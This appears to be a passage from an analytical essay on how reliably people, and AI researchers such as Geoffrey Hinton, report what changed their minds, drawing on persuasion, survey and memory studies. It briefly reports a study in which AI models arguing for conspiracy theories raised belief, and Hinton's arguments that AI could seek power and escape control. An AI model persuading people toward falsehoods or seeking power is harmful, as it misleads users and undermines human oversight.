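Other experiments show that arguments can change beliefs even when social pressure and personal attachment seem to sustain them. Many psychologists had argued that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they satisfy emotional needs or group loyalties. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Participants then talked with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. At random, the model either argued against the theory, answering the person's own evidence, or talked about something unrelated.

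In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people whose theory the model had challenged than among the others, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The dialogues cut belief by about 20% overall, and the effect had not faded when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment ten days and two months later.

The original paper counted 2,190 believers, but the researchers later found errors in the public data and inconsistencies in how they had screened participants. *Science* described these problems in 2026 in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected data archive that September. Its main analyses include 2,044 believers and still show a lasting drop in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help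 debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, also found an effect on antisemitic theories.

The comparison group also talked to the model, so the attention of a friendly AI cannot explain the result, and what the model said must have mattered. The messenger may have mattered too, since participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those who trusted AI and institutions more changed their minds more. But the experiment did not assign trust at random, so trusting people may have been easier to persuade for some other reason. Even people with minimal trust in AI typically lowered their belief by about 10 points.

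Changing the label on the same message is a cleaner test. Costello and colleagues noted that earlier research had typically found people less receptive to corrections, advice and persuasion labelled as coming from AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people on whether debunking conspiracy theories depended on the messenger being an AI. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the dialogues reduced belief whether people thought they were talking to a human or to a machine. *Just the facts* describes another experiment, with 1,297 people, in which the conversation was varied in eight ways and most of the changes made little difference to the effect.

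These results fit together if a label matters most when listeners can't judge the message for themselves. People can assess a detailed reply to their own evidence whoever gives it, but a bare recommendation gives them little to go on except its source. For the label to matter, it must also change how competent the speaker seems, and "human" and "AI" may differ less in perceived competence than "leading expert" and "stranger". To test this explanation, researchers could give people strong and weak versions of one argument, each under an expert's name or a stranger's, and ask afterwards what had persuaded them.

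Someone may be right that an argument's content changed their mind and still have been misled by it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models arguing for the conspiracy substantially raised belief in it, and those arguing against it lowered belief. People whose model had argued for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect.

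### Peers and messengers in researchers' accounts

Applying these findings to AI researchers takes some inference, because the participants were students, householders and other members of the public. Researchers have more practice in assessing technical arguments. They also have more reason to leave other people out of their explanations. Scientists are supposed to follow arguments, so "I started to worry because Hinton did" is more embarrassing to say than "I found the argument convincing". Anonymous interviews might reduce the embarrassment, but Cohen's results with sealed envelopes suggest that researchers would still overlook other people's influence.

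A convert's silence about colleagues is therefore weak evidence that colleagues did not matter. Suppose that a colleague's opinion was decisive for 100 of 200 converts, and that 30 of those 100 mention it, while 5 of the other 100 wrongly do so. A colleague was then decisive for 70 of the 165 converts who don't mention one, so silence lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%. Of the 35 who do mention a colleague, 30 are right, or 86%. These numbers are illustrative, but the same would hold wherever people rarely admit to a social cause and even more rarely invent one.

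Interviewers could also ask researchers what changed their colleagues' minds. Pronin and colleagues' results suggest that researchers would mention social influence more often when explaining their colleagues' views than their own, though some might exaggerate it.

A researcher can rationally trust an expert messenger. Cohen pointed out that the judgment of a group with similar values is evidence of whether a policy fits a person's own values, and an expert's judgment can also be evidence on a technical question. Suppose a researcher who has never studied AI risk gives a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She thinks a careful expert is three times as likely to become worried if it is serious as if it is not. Learning that one such expert is worried should then raise her estimate to 25%, even if she has not checked any of the arguments.

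A convert may be an especially informative messenger. In Cohen's first study, when Republicans backed the programme, students in both political camps liked a generous version more than a harsh one (4.94 against 3.70), so an endorsement seemed to carry more weight when it went against a party's usual position. Cohen had not predicted this. One explanation he suggested was that people trust speakers who argue against their own apparent biases. Researchers who spent their careers building AI and now warn about it fit that description.

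Trust among experts can mislead outsiders who count how many of them have come to worry. If three experts reached their worry independently, the researcher in the example should go from 10% to 75%. If the second and third worry only because they trust the first, she should stop at 25%, since their worry adds no evidence beyond his. All three may sincerely say that the arguments convinced them, and an outsider who believes them will count one expert's judgment three times.

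## Studies of remembered changes of mind

Political scientists and psychologists have studied changes of mind outside a single laboratory session by comparing people's accounts of the change with records of what they said before and after.

### Asking whether something changed a person's view

Pollsters often ask people directly whether something changed their views. In 2017, after news broke of alleged sexual misconduct by Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in Alabama, against four underage girls, a polling firm asked 575 of the state's voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Of these, 38% said less likely and 29% said more likely, which appalled many commentators. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think many of those 29% meant only that they supported Moore anyway.

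This habit of answering a different question from the one asked is called response substitution. A diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service "terrible", because the food is what they want to complain about. Similarly, people asked how their opinion changed may use the question to express the opinion itself. Graham and Coppock tested this by letting randomly chosen respondents state their opinion before answering the question about change. That cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

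They proposed asking a counterfactual question instead. In late 2019 they asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump, on a 1-to-7 scale. They then asked people to imagine not knowing that he had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family, and to answer again. The difference between the two answers is each person's own estimate of how much the news affected their support. About 72% gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was only 0.16 points.

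That estimate can still be wrong. To find out how wrong, Graham and Coppock used the case of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Few people outside his district had heard of him, so the researchers could measure the accusation's effect by telling only some respondents about it and comparing how likely the two groups were, on a 7-point scale, to support him. They asked a separate group directly whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him.

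| | Direct question about change | Measured effect on support | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% less likely, 2% more likely | +0.02 | −0.49 |
| Republicans | 24% less likely, 19% more likely | −2.01 | −1.07 |

The accusation greatly reduced Cornish's support among Republicans and had no detectable effect on Democrats, who presumably were not going to vote for him anyway. Answers to the direct question suggested instead that he had lost Democrats and kept most Republicans. Answers to the counterfactual question correctly showed a larger effect among Republicans, though Republicans reported only about half of their change.

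Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question about Cornish, but the researchers ran similar tests on nine other pieces of information. In 12 of the 20 comparisons (ten topics, two parties), answers to the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong, while answers to the counterfactual question did so in 3. Even the counterfactual answers differed significantly from the measured effect in 6 of the 20.

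*Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects four mistakes in the article, none of which changes its conclusions. Two are slightly misstated numbers and one is a pair of swapped column headings. The fourth concerns the three cases where the counterfactual estimate had the wrong sign. The article had dismissed all three because neither the counterfactual estimate nor the measured effect could be distinguished from zero. That is true of two of them, but in the third, Democrats' view of Cornish, the counterfactual estimate of −0.49 was clearly below zero. Democrats as a group therefore believed the accusation had lowered their opinion of him. The experiment found no such effect, although its margin of error was wide enough to include one of that size.

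A researcher who answers yes to "Did ChatGPT make you more worried about AI?" may simply mean that they are worried about AI. Interviewers have also asked AI researchers a yes/no follow-up question about whether a conversation changed their mind, and a yes could likewise describe only their current view. It would be better to ask how worried they are now, and then how worried they would be if they had never seen the chatbot or had the conversation. The second answer is a guess, but in giving it, a researcher who reports a change of mind may realise that they would still be fairly worried, which would suggest that the event was only part of the cause.

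### A criminal conviction measured three ways

The counterfactual question seemed to work for famous events too, although there was no independent measurement to check the answers against. In a study of Trump's indictment over classified documents, Republicans who answered the direct question said the indictment had increased their support for him. Their counterfactual answers implied a small fall of 1.6 percentage points in their intention to vote for him in the primaries. *Errata On Barari, Coppock, Graham and Padgett (2024)* corrects four errors in that study without changing its conclusions.

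Jack Walker, Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and Mackenzie Lockhart had one for Trump's later conviction. In *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events*, they used a survey that interviewed about 6,000 Americans every four weeks. On 30 May 2024, while one of its eight waves was under way, a New York jury found Trump guilty of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. About 38% of respondents had already answered that wave and the rest answered afterwards, so the researchers could compare the two groups. They concentrated on people who had said in the previous wave that they would vote for Trump, and got three different results:

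- **Self-reported change.** After the verdict, more than 60% of these supporters said it had made them more likely to vote for him, and 2.2% said less likely. The researchers calculated that, taken at face value, the answers implied a gain of about 6 percentage points.
- **Forecasts.** In the wave before the verdict, people had said whom they would vote for if Trump were found guilty and if he were found not guilty. About 10% of his supporters said they would stay with him only if he were found not guilty, which implied a loss of 8 to 10 points.
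- **Measured change.** Support was 1.5 points higher among those interviewed after the verdict than among those interviewed before it, a difference small enough to be chance.

In the next wave, people who had forecast that they would stop supporting Trump if he was convicted were 29 points less likely than the others to back him. But the gap was no wider among those who answered after the verdict than among those who answered before it, and similar gaps had appeared in earlier waves. When people said that a conviction would change their vote, they were mostly revealing that they were not very attached to Trump.

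The direct answers contained some information at the extremes. Trump kept 99.6% of those who said the verdict made them much more likely to support him, and lost more than half of the 0.2% who said it made them much less likely. The answers in between were nearly useless, since he kept 90% of those who said "somewhat more likely" and 92% of those who said "somewhat less likely".

The three methods don't measure quite the same thing, because people may have expected the verdict. Let G be a person's support for Trump if he is found guilty, N their support if he is not, and p the probability they gave beforehand to a guilty verdict. Walker and colleagues assume that support before the verdict is the weighted average pG + (1 − p)N. When the guilty verdict arrives, support moves to G, so the change is

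G − [pG + (1 − p)N] = (1 − p)(G − N).

The forecasts compare Trump's support after a conviction with his support after an acquittal. If his support would be 10 points lower after a conviction, and voters already thought a conviction was 80% likely, the verdict itself would lower it by only 2 points. Walker and colleagues therefore looked separately at supporters who had not expected a conviction, for whom the measured change should have been close to the forecast. They found no effect there either, so expectations cannot explain the mismatch between the forecasts and the measured change.

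The formula also helps in thinking about AI researchers. Someone who fully expected fluent chatbots by 2022 learned little from the release of ChatGPT, and could truthfully say that it didn't change their mind. But progress in chatbots may be the main reason they worry, and they might be much calmer if that progress had stalled. A capability shock shows up in the accounts of people who were surprised, and these may not be the people whose worry depends most on AI capabilities.

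Trump's voters had firm loyalties and an obvious motive to show them in a survey. They were also answering by choosing a candidate, which can't capture a small loss of enthusiasm. AI researchers who are new to the question of AI risk have far more room to change their minds, so the lack of change among Trump's supporters doesn't suggest that new AI systems have no effect on researchers' views. It is still relevant to researchers that a majority of a large group confidently reported an effect that hardly showed up in their own behaviour.

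### Remembering one's earlier view

An accurate account of changing one's mind also has to get the earlier opinion right. In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Writing such an essay tends to shift people's opinions if they feel they chose to write it. Bem and McConnell then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, before writing. The students' views had moved substantially, but they reported having held their new views all along. Students in a comparison group had no trouble remembering their earlier opinions.

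Nisbett and Wilson described a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman as a "truly stunning demonstration" of the same thing. Goethals and Reckman surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they invited the students to discuss busing in groups of three who agreed with each other on the issue. Each group also included a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side.

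The discussions moved opponents of busing well towards supporting it, and turned most supporters into opponents. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, warning that they would check them against the original forms. A comparison group who had not taken part in a discussion recalled their answers very accurately. The former supporters remembered having opposed busing, and on average they remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said that the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

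Reading an article can have a similar effect. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams had students rate from 1 to 9 their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, the students read a one-sided text that either agreed or disagreed with them, gave their current belief and tried to recall their original one. The first of the two experiments had 128 students, according to The Journalist's Resource. Students who read an opposing text changed their beliefs more, and students tended to remember their original beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been.

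The more the students' beliefs had changed, the more errors they made in remembering their earlier beliefs. These errors did not depend on how the students had processed the text or how well they had understood it, so reading carefully doesn't seem to help people notice that they have been persuaded. Grand Valley State University's *Do you remember changing your mind* quotes Wolfe as saying that people whose belief has changed tend not to remember believing otherwise. Jarrett (2017), writing for the British Psychological Society, notes the researchers' concern that people who expect their beliefs not to change may be less willing to take opposing material seriously.

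The political scientist Gregory Markus studied an American survey of the same people in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 the interviewers also asked them where they had stood on several political issues nine years before. Markus reported in 1986 that their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to the opinions they had given in 1973.

Some of that may not be a failure of memory. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recount the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some survey questions vary almost randomly from one interview to the next. He called these "non-attitudes", and found much more stable answers on symbolic issues. Someone who made up an answer on the spot in 1973 had no real opinion to remember, so their 1982 recollection could easily differ from that answer. This objection doesn't apply to the busing experiment, where the comparison group remembered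 their answers well, but it does apply to many AI researchers, who had never thought much about AI risk before they came to worry about it. A researcher who says "I used to think it was nonsense" may have had no firm opinion at the time.

Because people tend to remember having always held their current views, outreach groups may undercount their successes. A researcher who absorbs an argument and then feels they had always believed it will say that it had no effect. The same tendency makes the people who tell conversion stories an unrepresentative sample. Researchers who gradually became worried may not remember ever thinking otherwise, so they have no story to tell. Those who do have one are more likely to have changed their minds abruptly, or to have a public record of dismissing the danger. Converts' stories may therefore make sudden changes with a clear trigger look more common than they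 are.

People can also exaggerate how much they have changed. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had signed up for a study skills course. After the course, those who had taken it remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those still on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did little for the students' grades, so the improvement they saw came largely from underrating their earlier skills. Graham and Coppock cite several other studies in which people overstated how much their personalities had improved, and a review concluding that people both overestimate and underestimate change.

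Ross later suggested that both kinds of error arise because people recall a past view by starting from their present one, asking themselves whether they are likely to have changed, and adjusting. They would then remember too little change if they believe their opinions are stable, and too much if they believe an event transformed them.

A researcher who would have rated the danger of AI at 3 out of 10 in 2019, and now rates it at 8, might remember a 6 if she thinks she was always fairly cautious. If newspapers have since introduced her as a former sceptic, she might remember a 1. No one has tested this in an experiment on AI researchers, but the possibility is a good reason to look for what she wrote or said in 2019. A public convert also has a motive to exaggerate the change, since "I used to laugh at this" makes a warning more striking than "I had been wondering about it for a while".

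### Religious conversion stories

Sociologists of religion have long studied people who say their beliefs changed completely. James Beckford's article "Accounting for Conversion" (1978) examined how Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain described becoming Witnesses. They tended to describe a gradual process of study and reasoning, and seldom a sudden emotional experience. The movement itself teaches that people come to the truth this way. Evangelical Protestants, whose churches often treat conversion as a single decisive moment, are much more likely to describe a turning point. Beckford argued that such accounts follow the group's idea of a proper conversion, and that sociologists shouldn't treat them as neutral records of what happened.

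But a group can shape how people change their minds as well as how they describe it later. Someone who wants to become a Witness normally studies with members for months before baptism, so they may describe a gradual process of study because they went through one. Beckford's evidence shows that the stories fit the teaching, but only a record made at the time could have shown that a particular Witness had changed their mind in some other way.

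David Snow and Richard Machalek, in "The Convert as a Social Type" (1983), tried to identify converts by the way they talk. They listed four signs:

1. Converts rebuild their life story, so that events they once thought unimportant become steps towards the new belief, and old achievements may become mistakes.
2. They use a single scheme to explain things that they used to put down to many different causes.
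3. They resist comparisons between their new belief and other people's, since a comparison would make it one option among several.
4. They take on the role of convert in every part of life, and act as its representative at work and among friends.

When people reinterpret their past after changing their minds, it is harder to tell what caused the change. In Snow's fieldwork with Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted daily, some members said they had not known how unhappy they were until they started chanting. A sociologist who collected their stories might have concluded that unhappiness led people to join, when the members had only come to see their past as unhappy after joining. Similarly, an AI researcher who recalls years of nagging doubts may have come to see those years that way only after becoming worried.

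In a review article the following year, "The Sociology of Conversion", Snow and Machalek gave three reasons for not treating converts' accounts as direct evidence of why they converted. The group helps to construct the accounts, the accounts change over time, and people give them in retrospect. They recommended studying the accounts in their own right, which is reasonable for sociologists who want to understand a movement. Someone who wants to know what changed a person's mind can still use an account as a lead and check it against other evidence.

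The comparison with religion suggests two methods. One is to compare what a person says at different times, especially before and after joining a community that shares the belief. The other is to compare communities. If converts in one laboratory all credit a certain essay, while converts elsewhere who read it never mention it, the first group may have learned that explanation in their laboratory. But the essay may also have been discussed better there, so the comparison needs details of who read it, when, and with whom.

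The comparison has limits. Many religious groups ask members to give testimony in front of one another and praise the good examples, while a researcher who came to worry about AI on their own may have done neither. Stories can also resemble one another because the events did. Thousands of AI researchers first used the same chatbot in the same few weeks, so a shared explanation is less suspicious than it would be among people with different experiences. The comparison also applies to researchers who dismiss AI risk, since they have their own communities and familiar stories about previous scares that came to nothing.

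### Scientists' accounts of their own beliefs and their rivals'

One might expect scientists to do better, since giving reasons is part of their job. Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay tested this indirectly in *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), a study of biochemists who had argued for years about how cells store energy. Peter Mitchell had proposed in 1961 that cells pump protons across a membrane and use the flow back to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. Many biochemists resisted the idea, but it won Mitchell a Nobel Prize in 1978. Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed 34 researchers in the field and compared what they said with their letters and papers.

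They found that the scientists explained beliefs in two ways. In the empiricist style, which dominated the published papers, the data lead to the conclusion and the scientist is hardly mentioned. In the contingent style, common in interviews, beliefs depend on personality, training, ambition, friendship and stubbornness. Scientists used the empiricist style to explain views they thought correct, including their own, and the contingent style to explain other people's errors. They would say that an experiment had convinced them, and that a rival had too much invested in the old theory or disliked Mitchell. The rivals did much the same, crediting their own views to the evidence and their opponents' views to personal factors.

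Gilbert and Mulkay doubted that anyone could use such accounts to work out a single true history of who believed what and why, because a scientist's explanation varied with the setting and the scientist's aims. They studied how scientists construct their accounts instead. Their study therefore doesn't show that evidence played a small part in what these biochemists believed. If one side was right, its members may well have been more responsive to the data, and their unflattering explanations of their opponents might even have been accurate. But the study does show that scientists give this kind of explanation whether or not it is accurate, so a listener learns very little from hearing it.

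Pronin and colleagues' results would lead us to expect the same pattern in the debate over AI risk. Worried researchers and sceptics can both say that they follow the evidence. The worried can say that sceptics are protecting their careers or companies, and sceptics can say that the worried are caught up in hype or enjoy the attention. The best use of a rival's explanation is to check whether the social cause it names, such as a colleague or an employer, fits the timing of the change of mind.

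Within living memory, geologists changed their minds about whether continents move, and someone later asked them about it. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most North American geologists rejected the idea for the next half century. In the 1960s, surveys of the ocean floor found stripes of magnetised rock that matched on either side of undersea ridges, as they would if new floor formed at the ridges and spread outwards. Evidence from earthquakes followed, and the theory of plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, became the prevailing view within a few years.

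In a survey published in *Geology* in 1978, Matthew Nitecki and three colleagues asked American geologists whether they accepted plate tectonics and, if so, when and why they had come to accept it. A large majority did. The survey is good evidence of what geologists believed at the time, but weaker evidence of when and why they came to believe it. Some were looking back a decade or more, and by then textbooks gave a standard account of which discoveries had settled the matter. Respondents who were unsure of their own reasons could have repeated that account.

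Most geologists also had no expertise in the magnetism of the sea floor. A fossil specialist who accepted plate tectonics "because of the magnetic evidence" was probably relying on colleagues who could judge that evidence, and on seeing respected departments change their minds. The stated reason may then leave out the social influence that did much to persuade the specialist. The questionnaire could not separate that influence from the effect of the evidence.

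Dates would rule out some answers, since nobody can have accepted the theory in 1964 because of the clearest magnetic profiles, which appeared in 1966. Lectures and papers could show whether a geologist was already assuming that continents move, or still arguing against it, at the time they later claimed to have been persuaded. This check is harder to apply to AI risk. Geologists publish on how the Earth's crust formed as part of their normal work, so their views on moving continents tend to show up in print. A machine learning researcher could publish for twenty years without any reason to say whether they thought AI might escape human control, so the lack of any stated worry in their papers would not show that they weren't worried.

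## Geoffrey Hinton's explanations checked against dates

Geoffrey Hinton's account is easier to check than most because he was giving interviews and publishing closely related research in the months when he says he changed his mind. Many machine learning researchers leave no record of their views on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton has worked since the 1970s on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, between many simple units. He worked at Google from 2013 until spring 2023, when he resigned and began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

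### What he has said changed his mind

Hinton first explained his worry in the week his resignation became public. When Lazarus (2023) asked him in *The godfather of AI* what had changed, he said he was shocked that PaLM, Google's large language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that it might be a much better form of intelligence than ours and, if so, would replace us. He said he had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better.

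Other accounts from that week mention other systems. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reports that Hinton's view changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems that learned from much more data. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton said at a conference that models like GPT-4 were starting to do commonsense reasoning, and that they knew a thousand times as much as a person with far fewer connections.

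That November, Rothman (2023) described a different joke and a different model in the *New Yorker* article *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. He wrote that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. Hinton had thought of a one-line reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first answered that the line implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

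Hinton's most detailed explanation is that his research at Google changed his mind. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of personal notes, quotes him as saying that he was trying to design language models for analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages and can use much less power than a digital computer. Through this work he began to fully realise how much of an advantage it is to be digital, and that scared him. The notes don't include the interviewer's name or the date, but he speaks of his work at Google in the past tense, so he probably said this after resigning.

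The same idea appears in interviews with firm dates. In a June 2025 podcast transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), the host asked Hinton when he had begun to take the danger seriously. He said that ChatGPT's release had changed things for the general population, but that for him the change came when he realised that digital intelligence has something that makes it far superior to biological intelligence.

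### How digital copies pool what they learn

The advantage he means is the ability to share knowledge. The argument has four steps:

1. What a neural network knows lies in its weights. Digital computers follow instructions exactly, so the same weights can run on thousands of machines and do the same thing on each.
2. Each copy reads a different part of the internet and works out how it would like to change its weights to absorb what it has read.
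3. The copies average these changes and all adopt the result, so each copy gains from what the others read.
4. People can't do this, because every brain has its own wiring, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. We have to put our knowledge into words, and the listener's brain has to adjust itself in response.

In symbols, suppose that every copy starts with weights w and that copy i would like to change them by gᵢ. After averaging, all N copies have the weights

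w + (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.

With 10,000 copies, each one reads one portion of text but learns from all 10,000. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. Analog machines lack this advantage because the learning procedure exploits each machine's physical quirks, so the weights are useful only on that machine.

Hinton also estimates how much faster the digital method is. A sentence carries a few hundred bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights share about a trillion bits each time they average. A trillion divided by 200 is five billion, which is why he says digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing information.

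However, the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Yujun Lin, Song Han and colleagues found that 99.9% of what the copies exchange in this kind of training is redundant. That would cut the advantage to a factor of about five million, which is still enormous. A sentence can also convey far more than its few hundred bits to a listener who already knows the subject.

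Hinton made a separate argument about GPT-4 at the 2023 conference. If a model with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with about 100 trillion, its learning method may be better than the brain's. But he gave a reason for caution on the programme StarTalk in February 2026 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). A person lives for two or three billion seconds and so has far more connections than experiences, while a language model has few connections and a vast amount of experience. Brains may therefore be good at a different task, learning as much as possible from each experience.

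Hinton needs two further claims to conclude from either argument that AI is dangerous, and he made both to Lazarus. One is that an AI system able to set its own subgoals will seek more power, because power helps with almost any goal. The other is that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones.

### What he thought before 2022

Hinton already believed the claim about control eight years before he resigned. In "The Doomsday Invention" (2015), the *New Yorker* writer Raffi Khatchadourian reported a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. Hinton did not expect such AI before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether it could be controlled, Hinton compared the question to asking whether a child can control its parents. He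 said a baby can control its mother because of biological wiring, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He used the same mother-and-baby example with Lazarus in May 2023.

Until 2022 Hinton seems to have worried mainly about what people would do with AI. Metz reports that he left a job in the United States in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding, and that he is deeply opposed to "robot soldiers". Machines taking over bothered him much less. According to Rothman, when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers him from that time as an "ebullient advocate" of his approach.

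Hinton's description of his earlier view therefore holds up. He told Lazarus that he had always "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity, and the 2015 conversation shows that he already knew the argument about control and accepted its main premise, but went on with his research because the danger seemed far away. He doesn't exaggerate by claiming that he used to find the threat ridiculous. His forecast changed the most. In 2015 he expected human-level AI to be at least 55 years away, and in 2023 he thought AI might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five". In Bengio's formula for catastrophic risk, that change raises A, the probability that people will soon know how to build superhuman AI.

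### From PaLM to the resignation

Hinton has credited four things with changing his mind or adding to his unease. The table compares the date of each with what he said in public soon afterwards.

| What he credits | When it appeared | What he said next |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM explaining a joke | April 2022 | December 2022: analog computers deserve research because they could save energy |
| Copies sharing what they learn | Common practice for years, and mentioned in his own December 2022 paper | January 2023: names autonomous weapons as his worry |
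| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | January 2023: not significantly more able than existing systems |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Late March 2023: AI wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable" |

Google's announcement of PaLM included the model's explanations of several jokes. In one joke, Google hires an eloquent whale for its computer chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two different pods. PaLM explained that "pod" can mean a group of whales or a group of the chips. Hinton worked at Google and may have seen the explanations before the public did. Either way, the timing fits the statement in Metz that his view changed in 2022.

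That December he published *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper on a new way to train neural networks. The usual method, backpropagation, runs data forward through the network, then sends corrections backwards, which requires an exact description of what every unit did. Hinton's method replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on fake data, and each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. Because the method doesn't need that description, it could train analog hardware whose exact behaviour is unknown.

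Hinton also discusses "mortal computation" in the paper. Separating software from hardware, he wrote, makes it possible to copy a program to millions of computers and to train many copies of one model in parallel. Giving up that separation would make a network mortal, since its knowledge would die with its hardware, but could save huge amounts of energy. At a conference that month he imagined putting something like GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, into a cheap toaster that could chat with its owner. So he already knew the main fact behind the digital argument in December 2022, and he treated it as a benefit that might be worth giving up.

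In January 2023 Hinton recorded a radio interview, later broadcast as On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He explained that 10,000 copies of a network can share what they learn, and agreed that it was as if computers were telepathic. In May, after resigning, he gave the BBC almost the same illustration, of 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them learns (Fortune, 2023). But when the January interviewer asked which uses of AI concerned him, he named autonomous weapons. Asked for something subtler, he said he hesitated to predict more than five years ahead. He also thought it quite likely that people and AI would form some kind of symbiosis, and that AI would make us far more competent.

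By late March Hinton was speaking differently. In a CBS interview, he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said that it was not inconceivable. He gave Google notice in April.

The January interview is the best evidence that his worry came late, but it is not conclusive. The presenter asked about uses of AI, which naturally leads to an answer about people misusing it. Hinton later said he had censored himself while working for Google, so he may have been privately worried in January without saying so. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forum post, describes him as largely dismissive of apocalyptic scenarios in an interview before he resigned, but this is one listener's impression.

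Other evidence also points to the start of 2023. Hinton said on StarTalk that he became really nervous "in the beginning of 2023" about the idea that digital intelligence might be better than ours. He was recalling this three years later, but Lazarus wrote in May 2023 that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months. If worry about AI was keeping him awake, it had begun by early spring at the latest.

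### One change of mind described in parts

These dates make it unlikely that PaLM's joke triggered his worry. Eight months after PaLM appeared, he was still recommending analog machines, and in January 2023 he was still publicly cheerful about the long run. If he was already nervous at the beginning of the year, GPT-4 came too late to have started the change, though it could have strengthened his worry. He said in January that ChatGPT's abilities were not significantly different from those of earlier systems, which supports his later claim that its release mainly changed other people's minds.

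Of Hinton's explanations, the analog research fits the dates best. The published paper confirms that he was doing the work, and he dates his alarm to shortly after it appeared. But he can't have learned from this research that copies of a model can share knowledge, because researchers had trained models that way for years. The research could have changed how important he thought that fact was.

Hinton's own test results may have helped change his mind. He reported in the paper that on several small test problems the forward-forward method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well to new data. In June 2026, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled that he had always believed that making digital AI work more like our brains would make it smarter, and then suddenly realised that digital systems have something much better.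 Finding, after months of work on a more brainlike method, that the ordinary one still works better would be a good reason to drop that belief. This explanation is a reconstruction, since he does not mention the test results in that quotation.

On this reading, his explanations mostly describe different parts of one process. PaLM convinced him that these systems understood language, and the comparison with analog machines convinced him that they might overtake us instead of merely catching up. Either would have mattered much less without the other, because thousands of copies of a program gain little from sharing what they learn if none of them learns much. He made a similar point in the 2025 interview, saying that worrying about neural networks becoming smarter than people had seemed silly when they were very primitive. He also combined the two in his first explanation to Lazarus, moving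 straight from PaLM's grasp of jokes to "a much better form of intelligence". A summary of his University of Toronto interview, *The Godfather in Conversation*, also says that the kind of digital intelligence behind ChatGPT and PaLM may have an unexpected advantage over our own.

The accounts differ more in emphasis. In 2023 Hinton talked about jokes and PaLM as well as copying, but in 2025 he gave the digital advantage as the only cause. People usually name a turning point when asked for one, and for a scientist, an insight from his own research makes a better story than surprise at a chatbot. But few people in 2023 would have guessed that work on low-power hardware had alarmed him, so this reason deserves more weight than a more obvious one would.

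Hinton's analog research may still not have been decisive. Bengio came to worry within months of Hinton, and he credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than analog research. If Hinton had never worked on analog models, GPT-4 might have brought him to the same conclusion in March or April. More capable models were probably necessary for his change of mind, and the analog research may only have determined when it came.

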